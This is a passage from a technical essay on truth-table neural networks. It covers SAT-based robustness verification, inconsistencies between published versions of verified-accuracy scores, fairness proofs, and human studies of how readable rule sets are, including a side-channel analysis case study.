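TTnet has higher verified accuracy at low noise but lower at high noise. It is faster in all four cases, although the two teams may have used different hardware. The paper also lists an earlier result from Narodytska and colleagues, 20 per cent on MNIST at five seconds per image. That result is not directly comparable because they allowed the attacker to change at most 20 pixels and checked only 1,000 images.

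The solver takes very little of TTnet's time. Benamira's team tried nine solvers on MNIST at the higher noise level, and they took between 0.0008 and 0.0033 seconds per image. With the fastest, solving accounts for about 1 per cent of the 0.065 seconds, and preparing the formula presumably takes most of the rest. Assembling the clauses faster would therefore save much more time than using a better solver.

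The CIFAR-10 networks are much less accurate than those in the fan-in experiment, which reached 77 to 89 per cent. They have no real-valued first layer, because noise passing through one would not produce a simple list of unknown bits. The team also trained them on attacked images, gradually increasing the noise over the first 50 of 90 rounds. For CIFAR-10, the training noise was twice the test noise. Training on attacked images makes a network more robust but usually less accurate on clean images.

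### The same networks with different scores

The August 2022 version of the preprint reports higher verified accuracy than the 2023 revision and the 2024 paper. The largest difference is on MNIST at noise 0.3, where the figure fell from 86.24 to 66.24 per cent.

| Dataset and noise | Natural accuracy, all versions | Verified, August 2022 | Verified, 2023 and 2024 | Difference | Jia and Rinard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
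| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33% | 97.12% | 95.12% | 2.00 | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43% | 86.24% | 66.24% | 20.00 | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.23% | 34.32% | 32.32% | 2.00 | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.13% | 23.08% | 21.08% | 2.00 | 22.55% |

The natural accuracies are identical to the second decimal place, so these are almost certainly the same networks. The method finished on every image without timing out, so it should give one definite score for each network and noise level. The two sets of scores therefore cannot both be right unless the test changed.

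A changed test is unlikely to explain the pattern, because three of the scores fell by exactly 2.00 points and the other by exactly 20.00. Rerunning the experiment with a corrected program or stricter noise would almost certainly have produced irregular differences, like those in the verification times. On MNIST at noise 0.3, for example, the time fell from 0.559 to 0.065 seconds. It looks as if someone edited the scores by hand or made errors while copying them. The 2024 paper does not explain the change.

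Skipping the deletion of overfitted terms, described earlier, does not explain the lower score of 21.08 per cent either, because the CIFAR-10 network in that experiment had a verified accuracy of 22.79 per cent even before the deletion. In the 2023 revision, the main comparison gives 21.08 per cent for noise of 8/255, but an appendix gives 23 per cent for what appears to be the same network.

TTnet beats Jia and Rinard's binary networks at all four noise levels if we use the 2022 scores, but it loses at both high noise levels if we use the later ones, by 11 points on MNIST. The 2024 conference paper's figures are safer to cite because they are lower and more recent, although the appendix supports the older figure for CIFAR-10. Repeating the MNIST test on all 10,000 images would take about 11 minutes at the published speed, so anyone with the trained network could check which MNIST score is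 right.

### A twentieth of a second against a minute and a half

Benamira and colleagues report that, on benchmarks from a verification competition, TTnet with a SAT solver took an average of 0.06 seconds per MNIST image and always finished. α-β-CROWN, the winning program in 2021, took an average of 96 seconds and ran out of time on 13 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10, TTnet averaged 0.14 seconds and α-β-CROWN averaged 175.

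These figures compare different networks as well as different solvers. α-β-CROWN analysed the competition's ordinary networks, which have real-valued signals throughout, while the SAT solver analysed TTnet, a network designed to be easy to verify. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not compete directly in the competition, which tests verification programs rather than new kinds of network. The result is relevant to someone who has not yet chosen a network and would accept TTnet's accuracy, but it cannot help someone who needs a proof about an ordinary network they already have.

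That accuracy is a serious drawback on photographs. The August 2022 version of Benamira and colleagues' preprint includes results by De Palma and colleagues for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The TTnet figures below are the later ones, which are lower.

| Noise | Network | Natural accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | TTnet | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s | 0% |
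| | De Palma and colleagues | 78.19% | 61.97% | 113 s | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | TTnet | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s | 0% |
| | De Palma and colleagues | 51.43% | 27.87% | 237 s | 12.6% |

At the lower noise level, the ordinary network is provably robust on nearly twice as many images. A developer who needs to test a network only once before release can wait two minutes per image, and would probably prefer the network with the better score. On MNIST at noise 0.3, the comparison depends on which of TTnet's two scores is right, because an ordinary network by Xiao and colleagues reached a verified accuracy between them, 80.68 per cent, at seven seconds per image.

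The speed claim also contains an arithmetic error. According to the 2024 paper, checking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes two days with α-β-CROWN and 14 seconds with TTnet. At 0.14 seconds per image, TTnet would take 140 seconds. The paper's table shows that TTnet is still about 1,250 times as fast as α-β-CROWN.

Such speed matters most when a system must check each new image as it arrives. A device that reads handwritten postcodes could test every digit in less than a tenth of a second and pass any unstable result to a person. The solver would prove only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image. The proof also covers only changes of up to ε per pixel. Moving a digit one pixel left turns some black pixels white, a change far larger than 0.3, so the network may misread the shifted digit even if its answer for the original is provably robust.

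### Proofs that do not depend on test images

Verified accuracy describes only the test images, whereas a global property covers every possible input. A Boolean circuit lets us state such a property as a single solver query. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, introduced a SAT encoding for the global robustness and fairness of logic gate networks. They tested it on five datasets and found that these networks were suitable for verification and still predicted well.

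A definition of global robustness can't require stable answers everywhere, because any network that uses more than one class must change its answer somewhere. One option is to require them only where the network is confident. A simple form of fairness is easier to define. It requires that changing one protected feature, such as sex, never changes a decision if everything else stays the same. To prove this, the solver again compares two copies of the network, now with inputs that differ only in that feature, and shows that their outputs cannot differ.

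Benamira and colleagues said in the abstract of their 2022 workshop paper that they expected TTnet to extend to fairness. The method should suit their tabular networks, where the protected feature is a named input bit. A reader can check the small income model discussed earlier by hand, but a solver would be more reliable for larger models of the same data.

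## Whether people can read and use the rules

A solver can check a circuit that nobody could read, but the rules from tabular models are supposed to help people. Papers on truth-table networks tend not to distinguish between having a formula, having a short one, and having one that a person can use correctly. The conversion guarantees only that a formula exists. The formulas for the melanoma model, which has 9,472 rules, and for the image circuits are far too long to read. A program can measure a formula's length, but only tests with people can show whether they use a rule correctly. Neither the TT-rules papers nor the TT-Sparse paper reports such a test, so the evidence comes from other kinds of rule model.

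### How size affects readers

Soegeng and colleagues cite one study on this subject, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019). The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle simple logic.

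The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. In simulation questions, participants used the rules to choose a recommendation. In verification questions, they checked a recommendation they were given. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different.

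Rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Other experiments varied how often a condition appeared and how many intermediate concepts the rules used. An intermediate concept is a small formula used in several rules, either written out each time or defined once under a name. The table gives the average change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change | Medicine | Meals |
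|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Counterfactual instead of simulation question | +21.0 | +13.7 |

The last row comes from the experiment on size. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Lage's team says the number of lines and terms had a significant effect only for meals, but the printed p-values show the reverse.

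None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and think participants coped with harder rules by taking longer. Their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reports that accuracy was much lower in pilot tests with time pressure. A clerk with a queue of applicants might therefore make mistakes that these participants avoided.

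The type of question did affect accuracy. In the size experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. Someone who gets 95 per cent of simulation questions right would get only about 80 per cent of counterfactual ones right. But refused applicants and fairness auditors mostly ask counterfactual questions, such as whether the decision would have been different for a married person.

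In networks with several layers of filters, naming each first-layer formula keeps the later formulas short, but naming made readers slower in this study. However, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and names might save time when a formula recurs more often.

### Where the limit of 50 comes from

Soegeng and colleagues write in the TT-Sparse paper that studies suggest rule sets above a complexity of 50 "become functionally unintelligible", but the study they cite, by Lage's team, gives no such limit. The number may come from that study's size experiment, where the largest rule sets had ten lines with five output terms each, or 50 output terms in total. Participants could still use those rule sets, and the team didn't test larger ones. The analysis also fitted the same increase in difficulty for each extra line, so it cannot show that difficulty rises sharply beyond some point.

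The real limit for TT-Sparse could be lower, because its readers have to evaluate every rule and add up the weights, while Lage's participants could look for the line that matched their alien and ignore the rest. It could also be higher for an expert who knows the features and has plenty of time. A target of 50 is a sensible way to encourage short models, but it is a guess. By that standard, 20 of the 28 models in the TT-Sparse paper's main results would be unintelligible.

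### The same function in three forms

A more recent experiment gives better support for shortening truth tables. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) asked 186 people to act as soldiers at a checkpoint and classify approaching vehicles as hostile or harmless. The answer depended on whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there was another sign of a threat.

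Each participant learned one of three displays, which all gave the same answers in the eight possible cases. One was a table listing the risk in each case, much like a truth table. Another was a complete decision tree with eight endings. The third was a short tree that stopped as soon as the answer was certain. For example, it classified a vehicle with several occupants as harmless without any further questions.

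| Display | Median trials to learn | Average error rate | Recalled perfectly later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 47 | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Risk table | 50.5 | 13.1% | 48.4% |

Everyone needed at least 40 trials, because the test required five correct answers in a row for each case. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but most are small or medium by the paper's own statistical tests. The clearest benefit was in memory. Seventeen users of the two longer displays also reported making up a shorter rule. Their rule, a minimised form of the truth table, was that a vehicle is hostile if it has one occupant and at least one other suspicious feature. Only one user of the short tree reported doing this.

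Shortening therefore helps even when the table has only eight rows. The experiment tested one simple function on mostly young civilians, so it doesn't show whether a bank's staff could use a model with 100 literals.

Weights may be harder to use than rules. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested how well people could predict a model's output for mushrooms and for wine quality. With the rules in view, they were right 78.7 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine, against 63.9 per cent without them. People who saw weights, or a hybrid explanation, did not improve significantly. The paper's explanation is that people remember weights more easily, so displaying them helps less. Truth-table networks combine rules and weights, so the hybrid result is a reason to test them with people, although the study's hybrids may have looked quite different.

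*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports much higher scores for models of loans and fraud. Between 92 and 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, but this is an easier task than working out the whole prediction. Finance and risk staff preferred to use a "directional rule" in 57 per cent of assessments and a point-based form in 29 per cent, while AI researchers preferred the directional rule in 18 per cent and the point-based form in 72 per cent. Researchers who design a rule format for banks should therefore not rely on their own preferences.

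### Why complexity scores can mislead

Complexity scores depend on what a paper counts. McCluskey's method minimizes the number of terms, the image papers count two-input gates, and TT-Sparse counts literals plus the bias. The table applies these measures to three rules. For the gate counts, the rules are built only from AND and OR gates, and negations don't count as gates.

| Rule | Separate facts | Terms | Literals | Gates |
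|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six of a, b, c, d, e and f | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| At least two of a, b and c | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| An odd number of a, b and c | 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

The first two rules have the same number of literals and gates, but one requires a reader to check twice as many facts. The third looks twice as complex as the others, but a person can apply it by counting to three. It would need only two gates if they were XOR gates.

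TT-Sparse's measure also understates the reader's work in problems with more than two classes, because it counts a rule once no matter how many classes the rule has a weight for. The yeast dataset has nine classes, so a reader of its 77-literal model may have to add up nine totals.

Understanding a rule also depends on whether its literals mean anything to the reader, which no count measures. A loan officer can question a ten-literal rule about jobs, debts and missed payments because the conditions are familiar. A doctor could mechanically apply a ten-literal rule based on thresholded readings of gene activity, but would need to know what each gene does and why each threshold is where it is to judge whether the rule makes sense. Lage's experiments with aliens provide no evidence on this, because the researchers deliberately chose a subject nobody knew anything about.

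### Two rules that pull in opposite directions

Several rules in a set can apply to the same case and give conflicting predictions, which researchers call negative overlap. This weakens the common view that rule sets are readable because people can consider each rule separately. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports this defect in rule models from well-known toolkits. Weighted rule sets allow such conflicts by design and resolve them by summing the weights of the rules that apply.

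Suppose a lender approves an applicant if the total is above zero. The bias is −0.5, and there are two rules:

- +1.2 if the applicant is employed or owns a home
- −1.0 if the applicant owns a home and has a past default

A reader who sees only the first rule will conclude that owning a home can never hurt an applicant, and one who sees only the second will conclude that it can never help.

| Applicant | Total without a home | Total with a home |
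|---|---|---|
| Employed, no past default | 0.7 (approve) | 0.7 (approve) |
| Employed, past default | 0.7 (approve) | −0.3 (refuse) |
| Not employed, no past default | −0.5 (refuse) | 0.7 (approve) |
| Not employed, past default | −0.5 (refuse) | −0.3 (refuse) |

Owning a home changes one refusal into an approval and one approval into a refusal. Neither rule alone explains these decisions. The lender's policy becomes clear only from the totals: for homeowners, the decision depends entirely on past defaults, and for everyone else it depends entirely on employment. As a formula, this is

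(owns a home AND no past default) OR (employed AND NOT owns a home).

The single formula has four literals, the same number as the two weighted rules together, but it is much easier to use. However, it no longer gives the total, so the lender cannot use it to rank applicants. With three facts, a program can produce the formula from a table of eight rows. With many more facts, the table would be too large to list, and the combined formula might be far longer than the separate rules.

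### Specialists who could check their reading

In one published case, specialists read a truth-table network's formulas and compared them with known facts. In *Peek into the Black-Box*, Yap, Benamira and colleagues (2023) applied TTnet to side-channel analysis, which recovers secret keys from physical measurements of a chip. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes, so recording it can reveal something about the key.

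Masking, a common defence, splits a secret value Z into a random number m and Z XOR m. Each part looks random by itself, so an attacker has to combine measurements from the two moments when the chip handles them.

The researchers first simulated recordings of 20 measurements each, numbered from zero, with m leaking at point 5 and Z XOR m at point 10. The trained filters read nine neighbouring points, and the shortest terms that were enough to recover the key contained only x₁ and x₆. When the patch starts at point 4, these variables are points 5 and 10, the locations of the two leaks. Removing either variable made the attack fail. The attack also failed when the researchers trained a network on recordings in which m leaked at point 1, because no nine-point patch could then contain both leaks.

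Next, they used real recordings from a chip, with 700 measurements each. An ordinary convolution first condensed each block of 100 measurements into a bit. The formulas needed four of the seven blocks, which covered points 100 to 299 and 500 to 699. A separate statistical analysis, which used the known key, found that the mask leaked in the first range and the masked value in the second. In the best run, a single filter was enough to recover the key, and its trimmed formula was

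(x₁ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₅).

This is true when the two bits are equal, so it is the negation of XOR, the operation the chip used for masking. The formula therefore showed both where the two leaks were and how the network combined them. The researchers note that networks trained on the same data may learn different functions, and that such a clean result is not typical.

They could check their reading because they had planted the leaks themselves or could locate them using the known key. A lender can't do this because nobody knows the true formula for default. If a rule classifies renters with two credit cards as risky, a reader can invent a plausible reason but can't verify it.

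Even for these specialists, reading the formulas took a lot of work. One network had 198 terms with four literals. Yap's team removed terms and variables, reran the attack, and kept only what it needed to succeed. The short formulas therefore describe an edited network that can still recover the key, and they leave out other things the original network computes. The people reading the formulas had also designed the method. An attacker who wanted only the key would have chosen another network, since theirs needed 7,222 recordings from the real chip and an ordinary convolutional network needed 191.

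### Testing a rule set on its readers

A bank or hospital could test fairly easily whether its staff can use a rule set. The simplest way is to give them the rules and some records and ask what the model will predict. *Editable XAI* (2026) screens its participants with such questions, for example whether a rule gives a 30-year-old who works 50 hours a week a high income. The test should include cases where rules disagree and questions about what would change the answer, because people can answer easier questions correctly by looking at only one rule. It should also measure how long people take to answer, since Lage's participants dealt with harder rules by slowing down.

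A reader who can calculate the output may still fail to notice that a rule is wrong. To test this, the bank could reverse a comparison in one rule or swap two feature names, then ask staff to look for mistakes. It should also count false alarms, because someone who objects to every rule will always find the planted error. The heart-disease model discussed earlier, with its suspicious rule about low cholesterol, would make a good test for doctors. Lage's team left error detection to future work.

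Correcting an error safely is harder still, because changing a rule affects everyone it applies to. Suppose the lender in the example decides it was wrong to refuse employed homeowners with a past default, and deletes the second rule. Their total rises to 0.7, but so does the total for unemployed homeowners with a past default, whom the lender still wanted to refuse. Adding "and is not employed" to the second rule would correct only the intended cases. Higher accuracy doesn't prove that an edit is safe either. The Adult model's handwritten rule showed this, because it included an unusable survey weight.

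Staff who edit a rule should therefore see every decision that the edit changes. In the lender's example, a program can compare the decisions in all eight cases before and after the edit. For a larger model, it can run both versions on past records and list the people who would get a different answer. A solver can also look for changed decisions in cases that the records do not contain.
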